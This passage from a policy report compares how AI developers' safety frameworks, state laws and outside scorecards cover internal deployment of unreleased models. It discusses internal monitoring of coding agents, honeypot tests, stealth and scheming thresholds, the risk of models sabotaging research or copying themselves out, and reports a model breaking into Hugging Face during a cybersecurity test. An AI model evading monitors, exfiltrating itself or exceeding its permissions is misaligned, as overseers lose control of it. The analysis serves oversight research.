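This gives companies a reason to keep two documents, because a precise promise in the legal text can lead to a penalty, while the same promise in a voluntary text might not. The penalty is small, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. In New York it can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Companies might worry more about a lawsuit that exposed their internal records.

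SB 53 also makes it harder to drop a rule quietly, because a developer must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. Meta and Google both removed provisions relevant to internal models in April 2026 without mentioning the removals in their change logs. The companies had to justify these changes publicly if the changes were material and the documents are the frameworks SB 53 requires, but neither condition is certain. They might also have published their reasons elsewhere.

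### What other developers changed

Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate compliance documents. Its notes on its policy revisions from February to May 2026 don't cite any of the three sets of rules as a reason for the changes. It is therefore unclear, as with the Preparedness Framework, whether California could enforce the policy's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model.

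Other companies' texts show clearer traces of the new rules. Meta's promise to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and give "relevant authorities" a summary closely follows SB 53's reporting duty. xAI renamed its Risk Management Framework the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in December 2025, a month before the law took effect. xAI and OpenAI also use nearly the same words about a model's "integrations" into company systems that materially increase risk. The EU code has a similar phrase in its list of reasons to update a report, so both companies probably adapted it from the code.

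Microsoft added loss of control to its framework in February 2026, and Meta did the same in April. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories of the EU code must always assess. The timing is consistent with the companies responding to legal requirements, but models were also becoming better at working alone, which would have been a good reason to add the risk anyway.

California's SB 53 probably influenced Google's strictest rule on internal use less than it influenced the company's later one-paragraph section on governance. Google published the rule, which requires an approved safety case, on 22 September 2025, a week before SB 53 became law. The governance section seems to respond to the law's requirement that developers describe how they ensure that they follow their own processes. The section may be enough for California, but New York could ask for more detail.

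Amazon's 2025 framework would meet SB 53's requirements poorly on its own, because it ties its main safeguards to public release. Amazon may have a separate legal document, as OpenAI does, or it may not need one, since the law applies only to developers that have trained or started to train a model above the compute threshold.

### METR's example as a yardstick

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could respond to these rules more fully. METR wrote it for an imaginary company and based it mainly on the EU code. A November 2025 version also drew on SB 53 and added a section on internal-use risk reports. METR doesn't consider the example state of the art or believe that it makes the risks acceptable, so it sets a fairly modest standard for developers.

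The example is most useful for internal deployment where it lists the events that call for a test:

| Event that calls for a test in METR's example | When it would apply to Heron |
|---|---|
| Effective compute doubles | During training |
| A phase of post-training ends | Before or around the first staff tests in February |
| New teams get access | Before company-wide use in March |
| The model gets new tools or abilities | Before it can change production code |
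| The model starts running significant internal operations | Before its overnight experiments, if they are significant |
| The model shows new abilities on benchmarks | Whenever that happens |

After each test, the developer would work out which risk level Heron had reached and apply the matching safeguards. Effective compute doubles in just under four months at the 9-fold yearly growth used in earlier sections, so the first event alone would trigger about three tests a year.

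OpenAI's legal text says the company "may from time to time" run light tests. The triggers "may include" an updated release or a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. This wording does not clearly require a test before Heron's company-wide use in March. An auditor could date most of METR's events from access logs and training records, but would have to ask OpenAI when it first had reason to believe that the risks had changed.

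IAPS similarly proposes that the summaries developers owe the state should cover a model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. For Heron, means would include its scores on research and hacking tasks, and motive would include its behaviour in "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave. Opportunity would cover its permissions and how closely it is monitored. Developers would also report on employees' means, motive and opportunity, but would send this information to regulators confidentially, because it could show a malicious insider where the defences are weak.

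### Whether the rules added safeguards

The rules address some of what the frameworks left out. A large developer in California now risks a penalty if its published framework ignores internal use. State officials now have a right to information about unreleased models that companies could previously withhold. In Europe, a signatory breaks its commitment if it lets staff use a model it considers unacceptably risky, even if it never releases the model to customers.

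Safeguards that exist because of these rules are harder to find. OpenAI published its legal framework before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but it extended its monitoring only afterwards, in response to the break-in and to its findings about Astra. That framework had allowed it to monitor much less.

OpenAI responded to the rules mostly with general statements, and added safeguards because of its experience with its own models. A company with less experience of such failures could copy the statements without adding the safeguards. Heron's developer, for example, could write that it reviews the risks before extensive internal use, hold one meeting in February and send California a short summary in June. It might comply with SB 53 even if nobody ever checked what Heron does overnight.

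Lawmakers had a reason to leave the details open. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks changed repeatedly as their models did, and a statute that fixed particular tests in 2025 might already be out of date. But a law could leave the choice of tests open and still require each developer to define "extensively", name the person who approves internal use and list the events that require a new assessment. New York's requirement to describe these matters "in detail" might cover all three, if the state's regulator reads it that way.

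## What outside analyses found missing

Outside reviewers have paid little attention to what the frameworks require before staff can use a new model. Of the three main comparisons of these documents, only the Future of Life Institute's treats internal use separately. The other two cover related topics, such as weight security and protection against misaligned models, and some of their results describe versions of the frameworks that companies have since replaced.

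### What each analysis measured

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for whole domains, and each could decide how much weight to give any indicator.

SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, took a narrower approach and assessed only what each company had formally committed to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, and excluded system cards, research papers and blog posts.

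In December 2025, METR checked the same twelve companies' frameworks for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, but didn't grade the frameworks.

| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public documents and a survey | Frameworks only | Frameworks only |
| Closest measure to internal use | Monitoring and control of internal models | Safeguards against loss of control | None |
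| Result | No public plan at five of nine companies | Median score of 6% | – |
| Share of the total | About 4%, if experts weighted everything equally | 3.75% | – |

A company's overall result is a poor measure of how it treats internal deployment because the relevant items carry little weight, as the last row shows. Stelling and colleagues give a quarter of the total to risk treatment, half of that quarter to mitigation measures, and 30 percent of that half to safeguards against loss of control. A company that went from zero to a perfect score on these safeguards would therefore gain only 3.75 percentage points overall. In the Future of Life Institute's assessment, monitoring and control is one of four indicators in one of six domains, or one twenty-fourth of the total with equal weights.

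### The indicator for internal use

To do well on the Future of Life Institute's indicator, a company needs concrete plans, tied to particular capability thresholds, for detecting and preventing harm from misaligned models during internal deployment. It should also have published its methods for testing controls and a procedure for investigating suspected deception. General statements about monitoring don't count, and neither does research that the company hasn't said it will use.

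The institute found no public plan at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The last four have no published safety framework, so the result partly reflects missing documents. Of the five companies that do have a framework, xAI was the only one where the institute found no plan.

OpenAI did best because it monitors its internal coding agents. A frontier model reads each agent's full conversation, including its written reasoning, and alerts the company to actions that may conflict with the user's intentions or with security rules. The institute also cited Anthropic's "eyes on everything" logging plan and Google's promise of extra safeguards at the stealth level.

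The entry for Meta describes Meta's risk reports on internal use but adds that the company doesn't directly connect them with misalignment. That criticism seems a little harsh, since Meta's section on loss of control mentions internal deployment.

The experts did not grade this indicator separately. It belongs to a domain called Existential Safety, which also covers long-term strategy, safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in that domain, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F. The institute counted 9 relevant research publications from Meta, 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta's F is therefore weak evidence about its rules for internal models, even though no other grade covers those rules.

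### What the other scores pick up

Stelling and colleagues have no criterion for internal use. The closest are three criteria on "assurance processes", which are meant to provide evidence that a model won't cause harm even if it is capable of it. A company needs that kind of evidence before it lets a strong agent work on the company's own code. OpenAI scored highest on these criteria with 30 percent, followed by Google DeepMind with 22 percent and Anthropic with 14 percent. xAI, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

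Some companies scored much higher on security. Amazon led with 74 percent for measures that protect its models against theft, but got only 10 percent for assurance processes. These two scores are more informative about internal deployment than Amazon's overall score of 18 percent. They indicate that Amazon has detailed plans for preventing theft but few for dealing with a misaligned model that its own engineers are running.

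Companies can earn credit on other criteria regardless of who will use the model. Amazon received 75 percent for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, although Amazon's main safeguards depend on public release. A company could get the same score on this criterion whether it made the decision before staff got access or months later.

METR's count has the same limitation. METR found deployment mitigations in all twelve frameworks, but defined them as measures against "unauthorized use" of a model's dangerous capabilities. Employees are usually authorised users, and a misaligned agent may run with an employee's permissions, so a framework can meet this definition without protecting against either.

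### Where the counts conflict

Reviewers can reach opposite results from the same text because they ask different questions. METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI, Meta and Amazon at zero on evaluation frequency and Google DeepMind at 10 percent.

METR accepts a promise to test a model before deployment. Stelling and colleagues wanted a regular testing schedule, ideally based on both elapsed time and growth in computing power. OpenAI's 2025 framework makes the promise but sets no schedule, so it meets only METR's standard. Neither standard shows whether a framework requires testing to finish before staff start using the model.

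METR and the Future of Life Institute disagree more directly about Google's framework. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, based on version 3.0. The institute found no commitment to pause in that version or the next. According to the institute, Google said in 2024 that it "would" put deployment or development on hold, said in February 2025 that its response "may involve" doing so, and then dropped the language. METR may have counted a condition that implies a pause, such as having adequate security before further development, while the institute looked for a promise to stop.

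The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on this finding and suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Rankings also depend on which documents the reviewers read. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework, while the other two assessments also give credit for research and for information about particular models. The one-point lead means very little, since their appendix gives Meta 22 percent instead of 21.

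### One clause, two scores

OpenAI's rule for models rated High in cybersecurity leaves much open to interpretation. The framework requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and an appendix lists five claims OpenAI could use to show that the protection is good enough.

Suppose two reviewers use SaferAI's scale to rate how well this clause protects against misaligned models that staff are using, which SaferAI didn't assess. On that scale, 25 percent means that the text partially addresses a subject with limited information, and 50 percent means that it has decent information and a structured approach, but important gaps.

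| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Every model at High in cybersecurity | Only those that can also work alone for long periods |
| Is "large-scale" clear? | Clear enough, since company-wide use must count | No, a pilot with fifty engineers might not count |
| What must OpenAI show? | At least one of five claims for each route to severe harm | Whatever OpenAI considers sufficient, as there is no pass mark |
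| Score | 50% | 25% |

Both scores are defensible. The first reviewer follows the stricter reading in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the second follows the looser one, though the stricter reading fits the text better. Stelling and colleagues' actual scores for OpenAI's assurance processes vary in the same way. They gave OpenAI 50 percent for evidence that its safeguards would be adequate, largely because of the five claims, but 25 percent for its plans to develop those safeguards and 10 percent for explaining the assumptions behind them.

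If this question carried the same 3.75 percent weight as assurance processes, the reviewers' disagreement would change OpenAI's total score by less than one point. A reader interested in internal deployment would care a great deal about that disagreement but would hardly see it in the total.

METR would record deployment mitigations as present under either reading. It would still do so if OpenAI deleted the clause, because the framework's protections against misuse by customers would be enough.

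### Where the reviewers agree

The outside analyses agree most clearly that companies approve their own decisions with little independent control. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks zero for internal audit and found a clearly dedicated executive in charge of risk only at Anthropic. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

The Future of Life Institute's experts objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. They also couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without executives' agreement. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework also doesn't specify what happens when internal teams disagree. These gaps matter more for a model that stays inside the company, because customers and journalists can't find problems that the approvers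 missed.

There is less evidence on whether reviews happen before staff use a model, since most of the analyses don't cover this. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the period of internal deployment was "largely unassessed", and told OpenAI to evaluate the risks before broad internal use. It based this mainly on OpenAI's statement that outside testing had finished only after such use began. The institute wrote that no other company had disclosed whether testing or internal use came first, but its own survey table shows that another company answered "before".

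The scale of internal deployment is also often unclear. The institute had to define broad deployment itself for its survey, as many teams within the company having access for normal use. Outside reviewers of Google's argument about scheming couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant one division or the whole company.

The review of version 3.1 also calls Google's definition of its new threshold for stealth and situational awareness "notably vague" because it doesn't specify which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold. The reviewer considers this arguably the most important of Google's lower thresholds to get right.

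### Findings that newer texts have overtaken

| Finding | What the reviewers read | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic scores 100% for the frequency of its tests (Stelling and colleagues) | Version 2.2 | The current policy has no trigger based on time or computing power |
| Google sets no conditions for accepting misalignment risk (Stelling and colleagues) | Version 3.0 | High-risk internal deployment now needs approval at the stealth level |
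| Meta covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks (METR) | Its first framework | Meta has added loss of control and defined internal deployment |
| OpenAI's internal use is largely unassessed (Future of Life Institute) | Evidence up to June 2026 | OpenAI described a safety review before internal deployment in November |

Because of these changes, Google and Meta would probably do better on internal deployment today, but Anthropic would lose its perfect score for testing frequency. Anthropic does, however, now publish information about some internal models in its Risk Reports.

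OpenAI's result would depend on the method. The Future of Life Institute accepts blog posts as evidence, so the November rules should improve OpenAI's entry in the next edition. Under Stelling and colleagues' method, the internal safeguards OpenAI added over a year and a half wouldn't raise its score, because they aren't in its Preparedness Framework.

Some of the institute's evidence was out of date when it was published. Its review of frameworks used Anthropic's version 3.2 and xAI's August 2025 text, but both companies had issued newer versions before the 3 June cut-off. For xAI, this probably didn't affect the finding on internal monitoring, because its later framework still doesn't require any specific safeguard before staff use a model.

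### What the developers answered

Five of the nine companies returned the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. But the published table has only two answers to the question about what safety testing they require before broad internal deployment.

One reply came from OpenAI and improved on its answer to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, where it had mentioned only its rule for Critical models. This time OpenAI wrote that internal deployment becomes "a meaningful surface to consider" once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, because the model might then be able to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. OpenAI said it was speeding up work on evaluations, safeguards and operating procedures, but didn't say which tests a model had to pass before staff could use it.

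Z.ai gave the other answer, saying it had formal requirements for internal deployment that were less strict than those for release. Anthropic described its safeguards as a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varies from case to case, which an outsider can't check.

Another question was whether companies had a written policy of notifying authorities about a model too risky to deploy, even if they would never release it. Google quoted its framework's aim of informing governments about some models at a critical level. OpenAI said no, so no such policy would require it to tell the government about the model, even if staff kept using it. California's separate duty to report on internal-use assessments may still apply.

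### Thin texts and strong practice

The main objection to scoring published frameworks is that a company can protect its internal models well and write little about it, or publish detailed rules and ignore them. There are examples of both.

Z.ai has no published framework, so it would fail any assessment based on one. But it told the Future of Life Institute that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses every interaction for abnormal activity, and monitors outputs live. If these answers are accurate, Z.ai has stronger internal monitoring than some companies that have a framework.

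xAI is an example of the reverse. Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, despite having committed to share such results. Companies also differ in how far they say they have carried out their own rules. In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented, and OpenAI said that implementation was still in progress, a year after it had published the current version.

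Even an accurate description of a good practice can mislead a reviewer about what the practice leaves out. OpenAI told the institute that its monitor ran across "all standard internal coding agent deployments". The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was running in a cybersecurity test, which that description didn't cover.

Stelling and colleagues accept that a low score may not reflect what a company does. They defend their method by arguing that companies should make these commitments publicly so that outsiders can hold them to account. They also admit that they check only whether a commitment exists. A company could get a good score for setting a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it, or for hiring outside auditors who lack the necessary expertise.

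The Future of Life Institute tries to fill some of these gaps with its survey, but it can't verify the answers, so it has to assume they are truthful. It also acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has a poor safety strategy or just discloses very little.

The objection is especially serious for internal deployment. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, anyone could see that the document was missing. If a company skipped a promised review before giving its staff a new model, outsiders probably wouldn't know there was a model to review.
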